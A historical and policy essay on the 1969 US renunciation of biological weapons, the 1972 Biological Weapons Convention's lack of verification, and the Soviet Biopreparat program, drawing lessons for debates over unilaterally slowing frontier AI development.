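# The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Biopreparat program, and what the case implies for slowing AI

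## Biological weapons, the 1969 renunciation and the 1972 treaty in outline

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use disease or natural poisons to harm an enemy. The decision did not depend on other countries doing the same. The Soviet Union joined negotiations for a treaty banning such weapons worldwide and signed it in April 1972. In the same years, it secretly began building what became the largest known biological weapons program. Western governments suspected this but had no confirmation until a Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

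The case now comes up in arguments over whether one country should slow the development of frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time) before its rivals agree to do the same. It is one of the few cases in which a leading power gave up a dangerous technology on its own and outsiders later learned, at least in part, what its main rival did next. Supporters of an AI slowdown, meaning a deliberate delay, cap or pause, can argue that the United States lost little that it needed by renouncing biological weapons, and that an international ban followed within two and a half years. Opponents can cite the Soviet program, which others blame on the treaty's lack of inspections.

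### What counts as a biological weapon

A biological weapon consists of an agent and a means of delivering it. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) defines the agent as a disease-causing organism or a toxin, and the target may be people, animals or plants. Hospitals and vaccine makers handle many of the same organisms, so a program is offensive because of its purpose. An offensive program works to produce weapons for use, while a defensive one works on vaccines, detectors and protective equipment. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the Soviet Union ran both kinds of work side by side, often in the same institutes.

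Military planners classify biological agents by their expected effect on most victims. Lethal agents, such as those that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox, are meant to kill. Incapacitating agents are meant to make people too ill to fight for days or weeks. Planners thought an attacker could use them to sicken the defenders of a port or airfield, spare most civilians nearby and capture the installations intact. The distinction is a matter of probability, because an illness that most young soldiers survive can still kill the old and the weak.

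Nixon renounced biological weapons that "either kill or incapacitate" in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). The written version from the same day, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), covers lethal agents "and all other methods of biological warfare".

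Neither text mentions toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms. Botulinum toxin is the best-known example. A toxin does not multiply in the body or spread from one victim to the next, so it behaves like a chemical weapon despite its biological origin. In 1969 Nixon promised only that the United States would not be the first to use chemical weapons, so the country could have kept toxins if they counted as chemicals. The administration ruled this out in February 1970 by adding toxins to the ban.

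### The two programs in 1969

The American offensive program began in 1943 and developed in cooperation with Britain and Canada. By the 1960s it relied on three Army sites. Scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland did the research and development, crews at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah ran open-air tests, and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas produced agents and filled munitions. The program was in working order when Nixon stopped it. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". Before the announcement, a White House review had spent more than six months examining how much the weapons were worth to the armed forces.

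The Soviet program was older. Typhus and other diseases had killed enormous numbers of people in Russia during the First World War and the civil war, and in 1928 the Revolutionary Military Council secretly ordered work on biological weapons and defenses against them. Stalin had many of the country's microbiologists imprisoned or executed in the purges of the late 1930s. The program recovered after 1945, helped by what Soviet troops learned from captured staff and documents of Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological warfare unit in Manchuria. By the 1960s the Ministry of Defense had institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Zilinskas lists nine agents that this first-generation program turned into weapons, including smallpox.

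Zilinskas describes the Soviet program of the late 1960s as "treading water" and offers two probable reasons. Most senior officers had come to think that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. Soviet biology was also in poor shape because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and then Khrushchev, had kept modern genetics out of teaching and research until 1964, and his followers still ran many laboratories. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in the program's civilian branch, said that the military command had considered shutting the program down.

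That picture relies heavily on the memories of a few scientists, and one document seems to conflict with it. On August 17, 1967, the Soviet leadership issued a top secret decree that reviewed evidence of a large and successful American chemical and biological program and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, could not obtain the decree and found only a reference to it in the index of a closed archive. The decree and the stagnation may both be real, since an order to prepare does not prove that anyone built anything. As far as anyone can compare the two programs, the United States was probably ahead when it stopped in 1969.

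### What the 1925 Protocol banned and what the 1972 treaty added

For most of the twentieth century, the only international rule on biological weapons was the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Its main target was poison gas, which earlier treaties had already condemned. In a short passage on biology, the parties "agree to extend this prohibition to the use of bacteriological methods of warfare" (text reproduced in The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2026).

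The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of biological weapons. A state could develop, manufacture and stockpile them without breaking it, as *Geneva Protocol*, a guide from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out. The Protocol also provided no way to check compliance. Many governments weakened it further through reservations, the formal exceptions that a state attaches when it joins. The list of parties in *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating*, from the Federation of American Scientists, records two for the Soviet Union, which joined on April 5, 1928. The Soviet Union considered itself bound only toward other parties, and no longer bound toward an enemy whose forces or allies broke the rule. With enough reservations of this kind, the ban became a promise not to use the weapons first.

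The Soviet Union could join the Protocol and order a biological weapons program in the same year without contradiction. Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the defense commissar, more or less announced this position in 1938, when he said that his country still adhered to the agreement but was fully prepared to use such methods on an aggressor's own soil if its enemies used them. The United States signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not become a party until April 10, 1975. Its reservation kept the right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones.

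The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) banned the weapons themselves. It grew out of a 1969 British draft that covered biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and Nixon endorsed the draft's principles in the speech in which he renounced the American biological arsenal. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out the main duties. Under Article I, a party undertakes never, under any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article II requires it to destroy any it has or divert them to peaceful purposes within nine months of the treaty's entry into force. Article III forbids helping anyone else to obtain such weapons, and Article IV requires each government to enforce the ban on its own territory.

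Article I of the treaty bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this formula the general purpose criterion. It doesn't list forbidden organisms or set a limit in grams. No new discovery can therefore fall outside the treaty, but a laboratory growing anthrax may be legal, and an outsider has to judge what the work is for.

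The treaty provides no inspections, monitoring or other means of verifying that a party keeps its promise; the negotiators had dropped inspections. A government that suspects a violation can ask for consultations under Article V. If those fail, its only remedy is to complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, which may open an investigation. Each of the council's five permanent members, one of which was the Soviet Union, can veto that decision. The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three official custodians, with the United States and Britain. The Lieber Institute calls the lack of verification a major flaw. It notes that the best-known recent use of the complaint procedure was by Russia, which made what the institute describes as false allegations about laboratories in Ukraine.

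### Chronology

Most of the papers behind Nixon's decision are open to the public, but all Soviet documents from the time on the offensive program remain secret. Historians rely mostly on accounts from scientists and managers of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organization that carried out much of the later work. None of them had the clearance to learn how the leadership reached its decisions. Several Soviet dates are therefore uncertain, and the main alternatives come from NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile.

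| Date | Event | Where accounts differ |
|---|---|---|
| August 17, 1967 | The Soviet leadership issues a secret decree on chemical and biological weapons | Known only from an archive index |
| July–August 1969 | Britain presents a draft treaty against biological warfare | Nixon dated it August 26; a first version goes back to July 10 |
| November 25, 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons | |
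| February 1970 | The United States adds toxins to its renunciation | |
| 1969–1971 | Soviet leaders decide on a second-generation program, which is to use genetic engineering | Zilinskas also writes "approximately in 1972" |
| 1971 | A secret edict orders the creation of Biopreparat | NTI has a decree of 1973 |
| 1971 or 1972 | Smallpox breaks out at Aralsk after a weapons test | NTI gives 1971, Zilinskas 1972 |
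| April 10, 1972 | The BWC opens for signature; the Soviet Union signs | |
| August 1972 | Soviet officials tour former American weapons laboratories during their conversion to cancer research | |
| March 26, 1975 | The BWC enters into force | |
| 1979 | Anthrax escapes from a military plant in Sverdlovsk; Soviet authorities blame tainted meat | |
| 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defects to Britain | Zilinskas puts this in March |
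| 1990 | The United States publicly accuses the Soviet Union of violating the BWC | |
| 1992 | Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, defects to the United States; President Boris Yeltsin admits the program and in April forbids offensive work | |

The two accounts of when Biopreparat began may both be right. Zilinskas quotes the head of a Moscow research institute who recalled three government decrees, from 1973, 1981 and 1985. An edict of 1971 and the decree of 1973 could both have existed, with one account counting from the first and the other from the second. The date of the underlying decision is a more serious problem, because the range of possible dates starts in 1969 and Soviet leaders could have chosen to expand the program before or after Nixon's announcement. Despite Yeltsin's admission, senior Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to saying that the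 Soviet work was purely defensive.

### Restraint, reciprocation and defection

Unilateral restraint means that a state gives up or limits a capability without requiring others to do the same. Nixon's decision is a clear example. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, put it into force through *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which bound only the American government and required a yearly review of the remaining biological research. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years without waiting for Moscow to act. Nixon did hope that others would reciprocate. In the Public Papers of the Presidents, he says that the United States wished to set an example, and that the decision would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints", because American intelligence would keep watching. American and British agencies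 came to suspect the Soviet Union, but they could not confirm their suspicions until Pasechnik defected.

Reciprocation means that a state answers another state's restraint with restraint of its own. The Soviet government would have reciprocated if it had closed its production plants after 1969, or destroyed its stocks once the BWC required it to. Its signature in 1972 looked like reciprocation, but it gave up nothing by signing.

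Covert defection means that a state secretly does what it has publicly promised not to do. The term fits the Soviet program only from April 1972, when Moscow publicly committed to the treaty by signing it. Before then Moscow had promised only not to use biological weapons first, so a secret decision in 1970 or 1971 to build more of them violated no treaty. The full legal obligation began in March 1975. NTI says the violation lasted more than fifteen years and Zilinskas says more than twenty, probably because they count from different starting points.

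## The view that the United States gave up little and was right to do so

Defenders of the renunciation can accept that the Soviet Union cheated, because their arguments don't depend on what it did. They argue that the United States had little use for the weapons Nixon gave up, and that keeping them would have encouraged poorer countries to want them too. Officials put forward much of this case in secret meetings in 1969. The records are now public, so readers can see which arguments officials used at the time and which came from others.

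### How the review ran

Biological weapons were already in political trouble. In 1968 a nerve gas test at Dugway killed about 3,000 sheep. The next year the Army planned to send some 809 railcars of obsolete poison gas across the country and dump it in the Atlantic. After a public outcry, critics in Congress stopped the shipment and, according to Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare*, began to ask why a country with nuclear weapons also needed chemical and biological ones. Both scares involved chemical weapons, but people habitually lumped chemical and biological weapons together as "CBW".

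Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, disliked that label because he thought the armed forces needed chemical weapons, and he wanted to end those weapons' association with germs. In the spring of 1969 he asked the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defense officials, to review both programs at once. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of the papers from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records the later steps. On May 28 the White House issued National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59), which ordered the departments to study American policy on the two kinds of weapon. An interdepartmental group under Ronald Spiers of the State Department had to write the study, and it spent much of the summer waiting for the Pentagon. Kissinger extended the deadline to October 5.

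The Pentagon eventually submitted two conflicting papers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep biological weapons, while Laird's office wanted to keep only defensive research. The President's Science Advisory Committee, which brought in outside scientists, also submitted a report. Lee DuBridge, the director of the White House science office, and his colleague Vincent McRae argued the scientific side in the meetings that followed.

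The first full discussion took place on October 30, in a committee that prepared questions for the National Security Council. According to the minutes, published as the council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Kissinger set out three choices. The United States could keep a full capability, including lethal agents and an option to use them first. It could keep only incapacitating weapons. Or it could keep only research, in which case it had to decide whether the research should serve attack as well as defense.

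In a memorandum to Nixon on November 17, Kissinger split the research choice in two, which made four options. He recommended research for defense only, which every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported, and the outcome was close to settled before the council met the following afternoon. Nixon opened that meeting by calling biological and chemical warfare a "difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the memorandum and the minutes of the meeting.

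### Why officials thought the weapons dispensable

The main objection was that disease is a slow way to retaliate. American doctors would first have to notice an outbreak and work out that an enemy had caused it. The armed forces would then have to strike back and wait for their own agent to incubate. DuBridge estimated perhaps two weeks for incubation and another two to retaliate. In a summary of the NSSM 59 study, the National Security Council staff added that the effects were hard to predict and confine, even within a large target area. They concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility".

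The staff regarded lethal biological agents as weapons against whole populations, and the United States could already threaten any population with its nuclear missiles and bombers. In an all-out war, germs would probably add nothing. Kissinger asked in October why anyone would need biological weapons after using nuclear ones. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs, replied that it depended on how much destruction the United States wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe would spread to Eastern Europe.

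One weakness of the nuclear argument is that a nuclear threat deters a germ attack only if the attacker believes it, and a president might hesitate to start a nuclear war over an outbreak of uncertain origin. DuBridge seems to have shared this concern, since he told the council that it would be better to turn to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. Nixon kept the chemical arsenal, so he still had a response short of nuclear war.

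Incapacitating weapons had a narrower purpose. Vannoy imagined an island whose defenders would come down with a high fever and be too ill to resist a landing. McRae answered that the government had little data on how well this would work. Kissinger later told the council that the American agent was "lethal to anyone without two nurses". The staff saw an advantage only in striking first at an unprepared enemy that could not escalate, which in practice meant a poor country. Most governments would have considered such an attack illegal.

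Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on arms control, made a different argument, which assumes that the weapons work. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls visiting Fort Detrick in 1963. An officer showed him a building for producing anthrax and explained that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson took this as the best possible reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it benefited from mass killing staying expensive. If American researchers found a cheap way to do it, they would be helping every government that could copy them.

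Officials accepted his premise. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and the council staff thought that virtually any industrial nation could make the agents. But Kissinger left the point out of the arguments he listed for Nixon, and according to the minutes, nobody raised it on November 18. It may have reached the president privately. Meselson and Kissinger had worked in neighboring buildings at Harvard and eaten in the same lunchroom, and Meselson sent him papers on the subject. Meselson also says that Kissinger gave Nixon *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and that it made a big impression. These memories are more than fifty years old, and the interview contains some clear errors, such as crediting Ronald Reagan with a missile treaty that Nixon signed.

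### What Nixon hoped to gain

Nixon talked to the council mostly about politics. He called public relations very important and asked for a positive statement, timed for the Monday newspapers, that would present the decision as leadership with national security in mind. Laird complained that the study lacked a plan for handling Congress and the press. He had told Kissinger by telephone the day before that people could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare.

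Vietnam made the timing attractive, because critics at home and abroad were attacking the United States for using tear gas and herbicides there. Jonathan Tucker, whose *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) examines the decision, suggests in Issues in Science and Technology that Nixon may have hoped to deflect this criticism while keeping the option to modernize the chemical arsenal. The documents fit his suggestion. Kissinger's order putting the decision into force kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides from the promise not to use chemicals first. Nixon had told the council that the country needed tear gas and would use it.

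Congress was also making the biological program harder to run. The government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) lists a law approved on November 19, the day after the council met, and amended a year later. The law restricted the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of lethal chemical agents and all biological agents. Nixon could take credit for giving up a program that faced growing legal limits.

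The calculation only partly succeeded. According to the *Preface* to the published documents, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the announcement was supposed to ease Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol and a new treaty on biological weapons. The Senate ratified neither in Nixon's first term. Laird was also disappointed in his effort to protect chemical weapons. Mauroni writes that Congress kept treating the two kinds of weapon as one subject, and that the plans to modernize the chemical arsenal ran into severe difficulty.

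### General Wheeler's objections

On November 18, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping biological weapons. He thought their main value was deterrence. Without them, a president who faced a biological attack would have to choose between a massive conventional response and a nuclear one, which risked escalation. No other Western country had a program that the United States could rely on instead.

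Wheeler also warned that if the Army closed Pine Bluff, which could begin production within 30 days, reopening it would take two to three years. Keeping it open was cheap, since the government spent $7 million a year on agents and delivery systems. Research, development and testing made up four-fifths of the program. He wanted to keep the existing stockpile and the option of producing more because the United States could not verify what its enemies had.

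Vannoy had also argued in October that if the superpowers agreed on strict limits to nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force that it could not match. Given what the Soviet Union built over the next twenty years, he was right to worry.

At the meeting, Wheeler's colleagues responded to his point about deterrence but not to the problem of slow rebuilding. DuBridge repeated that a reply in kind would come too late to have much military value, and Laird said that biological weapons did not deter. Richard Pedersen of the State Department had suggested in October that commercial plants might shorten the rebuilding delay in wartime. Vannoy conceded that this was possible but said that delivery systems would be as hard to produce as the agents. The delay matters only if the United States would want to retaliate with biological weapons, so anyone who accepted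 DuBridge's argument had little reason to fear it.

Both sides agreed that the United States had little ability to find out what the Soviet Union was doing. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, had prepared a briefing that began by admitting how little his agency knew about Soviet capabilities and intentions. In October Kissinger could cite only a Czech chemist, who had told him of a major effort but did not know whether it was chemical or biological. Vannoy said that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether a country was producing the weapons. Wheeler saw this ignorance as a reason to keep a stockpile. The council staff thought a stockpile would not help, because the United States could not retaliate if it could not recognize an attack or identify the attacker. They favored public health and better warning devices instead.

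The staff had the stronger argument about a secret attack. Wheeler's argument is more convincing for an open war between armies, in which the Americans would know who had attacked them and a commander might want a weapon between conventional bombs and nuclear ones. Even then, the commander would have had chemical weapons, which act at once.

Wheeler gave way before the meeting ended. He said that the Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones and would like a minimal program "pointed to defense". He gave no reason, but he may have given way because no other agency supported him on biological weapons and because the stockpile, by his own account, amounted to pounds rather than tons. He had allies on chemical weapons, which Laird and DuBridge both defended as a deterrent in the same discussion. Wheeler kept those weapons, which he valued more than the biological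 ones he lost. Secretary of State William Rogers remarked that there was "not really much disagreement".

### Whether the weapons worked

In his written statement, Nixon justified the decision by citing the "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" of biological weapons, and warned that they might cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false". The United States had spent years testing the weapons in the open air. In Operation Shady Grove, a series of twenty night trials over the Pacific in 1964, an aircraft released bacteria upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys, and the bacteria remained infectious far downwind. In Tucker's view, the trials showed that an attack on a whole city was feasible and that the agents behaved fairly predictably under a wide range of conditions. None of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to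 person, so they could not have started a global epidemic.

The officials of 1969 spoke as if they knew little of this. DuBridge told the council that nobody knew how a biological attack would spread and that epidemics were possible. McRae had better reason to doubt the island plan. A trial on monkeys can show that an agent infects at a distance, but a commander can't use it to predict how many soldiers will be too sick to fight on the morning of a landing. His doubt about battlefield use does not support the broader claim that the weapons were too erratic to kill large numbers of people.

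Accounts also differ on how much the United States had to give up. Tucker describes large volumes of agent loaded into munitions and kept in refrigerated bunkers, but Vannoy said in October that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agent. Decay may explain some of the gap, because all biological agents lose strength in storage and the government had stopped replacing them until the review was over. If the Chiefs described the lethal stocks correctly, the most valuable thing Nixon gave up was the ability to produce more within a month.

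The field trials showed that the weapons could probably have killed on an enormous scale, which rules out the simplest defense of the decision, that they were useless. The decision can still be defended on the narrower ground that the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, gained little from a second means of mass killing and had good reason to fear that other countries would acquire their first. Tucker thinks it plausible that Nixon was trying to mislead those countries by telling the world that biological weapons had little military value, which could discourage poorer states from seeking a "poor man's atomic bomb". If so, the false explanation served American interests better than an honest report of the trials would have.

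Ed Regis, whose history of the American program Tucker reviewed, judges the decision naive and a grand failure because the Soviet Union and others continued their programs. Tucker finds this too harsh. He thinks many more states would have pursued biological weapons if the United States had not discredited them by giving up its own. This is a judgment, since nobody can count the programs that governments never started. But Regis would also have to show that American weapons would have held back the Soviet program, which had existed alongside the American one since the Second World War.

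### Toxins

Officials soon disagreed over whether the Army could keep toxins, because the announcement of November 25 had left them out. By December the New York Times was reporting the dispute, and the Defense Department prepared a paper in response. The American arsenal included two toxins, one lethal and one incapacitating. In Meselson's account, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins however they were made, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all. Laird took a middle position that would allow the Army to have chemically synthesized toxins but not those from living organisms.

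One argument against keeping toxins was that making bacterial toxins in quantity would require the Army to grow bacteria in the same kind of plant it had used for biological weapons. Foreign governments would see Pine Bluff still operating and have only Washington's word that it made only toxins. Kissinger had described the same difficulty with other countries' plants in October. He said that without an obtrusive inspection, the United States could not tell whether a plant was producing biological weapons at all, let alone whether they were for attack or defense. If the United States kept such plants for toxins, any other government could do the same and give the same explanation. Laird's compromise would have avoided bacterial production, but once someone used a toxin in battle, it would be hard to tell whether it came from chemical synthesis or from microbes.

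Meselson argued for a complete ban in a paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", which the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates to January 1970. He remembers Kissinger recommending the middle position to Nixon, probably to avoid a quarrel with Laird. Nixon chose the complete ban. Kissinger later told Meselson that only one section of the paper had mattered to the president. That section dealt with Nixon's authority and credibility, and borrowed a line from a Washington Post editorial that asked how he could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. The editorial overstated what Nixon had done, since he had promised only not to use nerve gas first. If Meselson's secondhand account is right, Nixon was much more concerned about looking inconsistent than about toxins as weapons.

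### The research that NSDM 35 still allowed

Kissinger's order of November 25, National Security Decision Memorandum 35 (NSDM 35), limited the biological program to research for defense. It still allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that researchers had to study to know what defenses the country needed.

The exception came out of the argument in October. Vannoy had insisted that the United States needed offensive weapons to test its defenses, so purely defensive research was pointless. Kissinger asked how anyone could tell the two kinds of research apart. Edward Proctor of the CIA said that a defensive program would not prepare for mass production. McRae proposed leaving out engineering development, the work that turns a laboratory agent into something a factory can produce quickly. Warren Nutter of the Defense Department thought any line would be hard to draw.

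Spiers thought the exception for offensive research done for defensive purposes conflicted with the British draft treaty, which he read as forbidding such research. NSDM 35 endorsed the draft's principles but kept the exception. The exception probably made the decision easier for the Chiefs to accept, because scientists could keep studying what an enemy might do.

A country that expects others to cheat has good reason to want such a rule, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Nixon's public statement mentioned immunization and safety measures and left out the exception. The Soviet government doubted that the Americans had stopped, even while the Army destroyed its stocks in public, and the secret text would have supported those doubts. But the exception did not allow the Army to keep its weapons. In the same order, Kissinger told Laird to recommend how to dispose of them.

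### Why Washington never reversed the decision

After the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Carter administration questioned Moscow about it through its embassy, in exchanges that Mauroni includes in his collection. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to restart production of chemical weapons, a closely related field, to rearm against the Soviet Union, but he did not restart the biological weapons program.

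This follows from the reasoning of 1969, when Nixon's advisers did not count on Soviet good faith. Kissinger had told Nixon that the British draft provided for no on-site verification, and the officials in the October meeting discussed a treaty on that basis. Pedersen argued that if the United States was going to limit itself anyway, it could support a treaty for whatever it might get in return. The later evidence of cheating meant that Washington had got less from the treaty, but it did not make biological weapons a faster or more useful means of retaliation.

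Resuming the biological weapons program would also have been difficult. Wheeler estimated that the Army would need two to three years to restore production, and after 1975 the United States would have had to break the BWC or withdraw from it first. A reversal would also have given Moscow a public excuse for the program it was hiding. Better vaccines, detectors and intelligence were more useful than biological weapons against a secret Soviet arsenal, and NSDM 35 allowed all of them. The argument for reversal would have been much stronger in the situation Vannoy described, where a nuclear agreement was so strict that the United States could no longer rely on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. The superpowers never came close to such an agreement during the Cold War.

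## The view that the Soviet Union exploited American restraint

Critics of Nixon's decision think Soviet bad faith is the main thing to remember about it, though the defense of the decision does not depend on Soviet good faith. The dates seem to support the critics. The United States destroyed its stockpile in 1971 and 1972, Milton Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote the standard history of the Soviet program with Zilinskas. He says the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of that program "precisely at the end of 1971". A few months later, the Soviet Union signed the treaty that banned it.

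On this reading, American restraint gave Soviet planners an opportunity, because a secret weapon is most useful against an enemy who does not expect it. Zilinskas thinks the military argument for the new program was based on surprise. The Soviet Union would have weapons that its enemies did not know about and could not defend against, and after a nuclear war it would recover sooner than the United States. The treaty made the weapons easier to keep secret, because other governments would tend to assume that a country that had signed the ban was obeying it.

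Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders thought this way. Zilinskas quotes the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, as telling the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" but would continue "massive military programs". The quotation is secondhand, and Brezhnev was defending better relations with the West in general. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, portrayed the Soviet signature on the BWC as a cynical deception, made for propaganda while the military continued its weapons program.

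### Critics from the Reagan years to the AI debate

American officials criticized the BWC long before they could prove that the Soviet Union was breaking it. In 1986 Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official in the Reagan administration, told a House committee that the treaty was deficient and unfixable. Regis, the historian who called the renunciation naive, blamed Nixon's decision rather than the treaty.

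Adam Thierer has since used the Soviet case to argue against proposals to ban or pause AI development, in a 2023 study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He writes that the Soviet Union "immediately ignored the treaty" after signing it, and he names South Africa and Iraq as later violators. In the key points of the study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, he predicts that "no major global power is going to preemptively tie its hands" on AI while its adversaries advance.

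That prediction, read as a general rule about great powers, does not fit the case he cites, because the United States did give up its biological weapons in 1969. The case better fits his warning that a country that gives something up cannot assume its rivals will do the same, even if they sign a treaty promising to. Thierer accepts that treaties can shape international norms "even when they lack teeth".

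Other opponents of AI agreements reach similar conclusions without mentioning Biopreparat. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) argues that "unilateral disarmament does not work". Its main evidence is that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, warns that China might enter AI talks to slow the United States down, and cites both Soviet and Chinese behavior as precedents. This is close to the critics' reading of 1972. But Lewis also thinks that biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use". If he is right, the Soviet Union gained less from its deception than the size of its program suggests.

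### The organization behind the second-generation program

The top secret edict of 1971 made modern biotechnology a military priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, covered the use of biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Zilinskas describes it as the start of a broad civilian program. The edict would also have helped explain why the country was suddenly investing so much in microbiology.

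The General Staff of the armed forces replaced the office that had managed the old program with a new one, the 15th Directorate. Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor and former health minister, had run the old office since the 1950s and led its successor until 1985. His directorate controlled the military institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and Biopreparat secretly reported to it.

Biopreparat had a believable cover because it looked like part of a large Soviet civilian industry that already used microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein. About 15 percent of the work at its institutes was civilian, partly to give the staff something to tell their neighbors. Scientists at Obolensk, south of Moscow, worked on bacteria, and those at a Siberian institute later known as Vector worked on viruses. Pasechnik, who later defected, directed a third institute, in Leningrad. A plant at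 Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan developed agents for production.

Biopreparat's program to develop weapons against people was code-named Ferment. The Ministry of Agriculture ran a sister program, Ekology, which developed livestock and crop diseases as weapons at institutes in Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. The Ministry of Health also had major facilities in the program and controlled the anti-plague system, a network of institutes and stations that tracked dangerous infections in nature. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across Biopreparat and the Ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health, in addition to the test site in the Aral Sea.

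At least seven or eight of the plants were reserve factories, which were to start production on government orders if a major war with the United States seemed to be coming. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have begun making agents by the thousands of tons within a year of the order. They would have taken longer to start than Pine Bluff, which needed 30 days, but could have made far more. This is an estimate of what the plants could have produced in a mobilization, and it is little guide to how much agent the Soviet Union had in storage.

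### How cover stories and clearances hid the program

Security officers gave each Biopreparat institute two cover stories, which they called legends. The open legend, for the public and most of the staff, was that the institute did civilian research. The closed legend, for people who could see this was not the whole truth, was that it worked on defense against biological attack. Only employees with a special F clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, about 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance.

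The KGB, the Soviet security service, kept two departments inside each institute to guard the documents and control all communications. Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings in which KGB officers said that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists found this crude. Staff at the military institutes knew about the BWC, but Biopreparat scientists claim that nobody told them about it. When the newspaper Pravda reported that the treaty had entered into force, it left out Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons.

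These claims of ignorance warrant some caution, since former weapons scientists have an obvious reason to make them. Domaradskij, who headed a research council for the program, said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand what the work was for. A junior technician may have believed the closed legend, but a department head who was working on how to spread an agent over a large area is less likely to have done so.

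The secrecy also kept most of the Soviet state from knowing about the program. Zilinskas says that it was classified more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal, and that probably only a few people even on the General Staff knew of it when the leadership decided to expand it. Between 1990 and 1993, the researcher John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former senior Soviet planners about military strategy. According to Zilinskas, the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two volumes that Hines's team published. Some of the planners must have known about Pasechnik's defection by then, so a few were probably keeping quiet, but others may not have known about the program.

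By 1990 perhaps four men in the leadership had a full picture of the program: the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, the defense minister, the head of the KGB, and Lev Zaikov, who supervised the defense industry for the Central Committee. Even Gorbachev received false information about it, in a three-page memorandum that Zaikov sent him that May. Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Foreign governments therefore had little chance of learning the truth from Soviet diplomats, who often did not know it themselves.

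### What the documents prove and what insiders claim

The evidence is strongest that the program existed and that the leadership knew about it. Besides Yeltsin's admission, historians have Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 that came to light in 2006, an important exception to the secrecy around Soviet records. The papers show that the Politburo discussed the program from November 1986, under the name "Special Problems". Based on them, Leitenberg considers it certain that Gorbachev knew of the offensive program while he was denying it to President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher.

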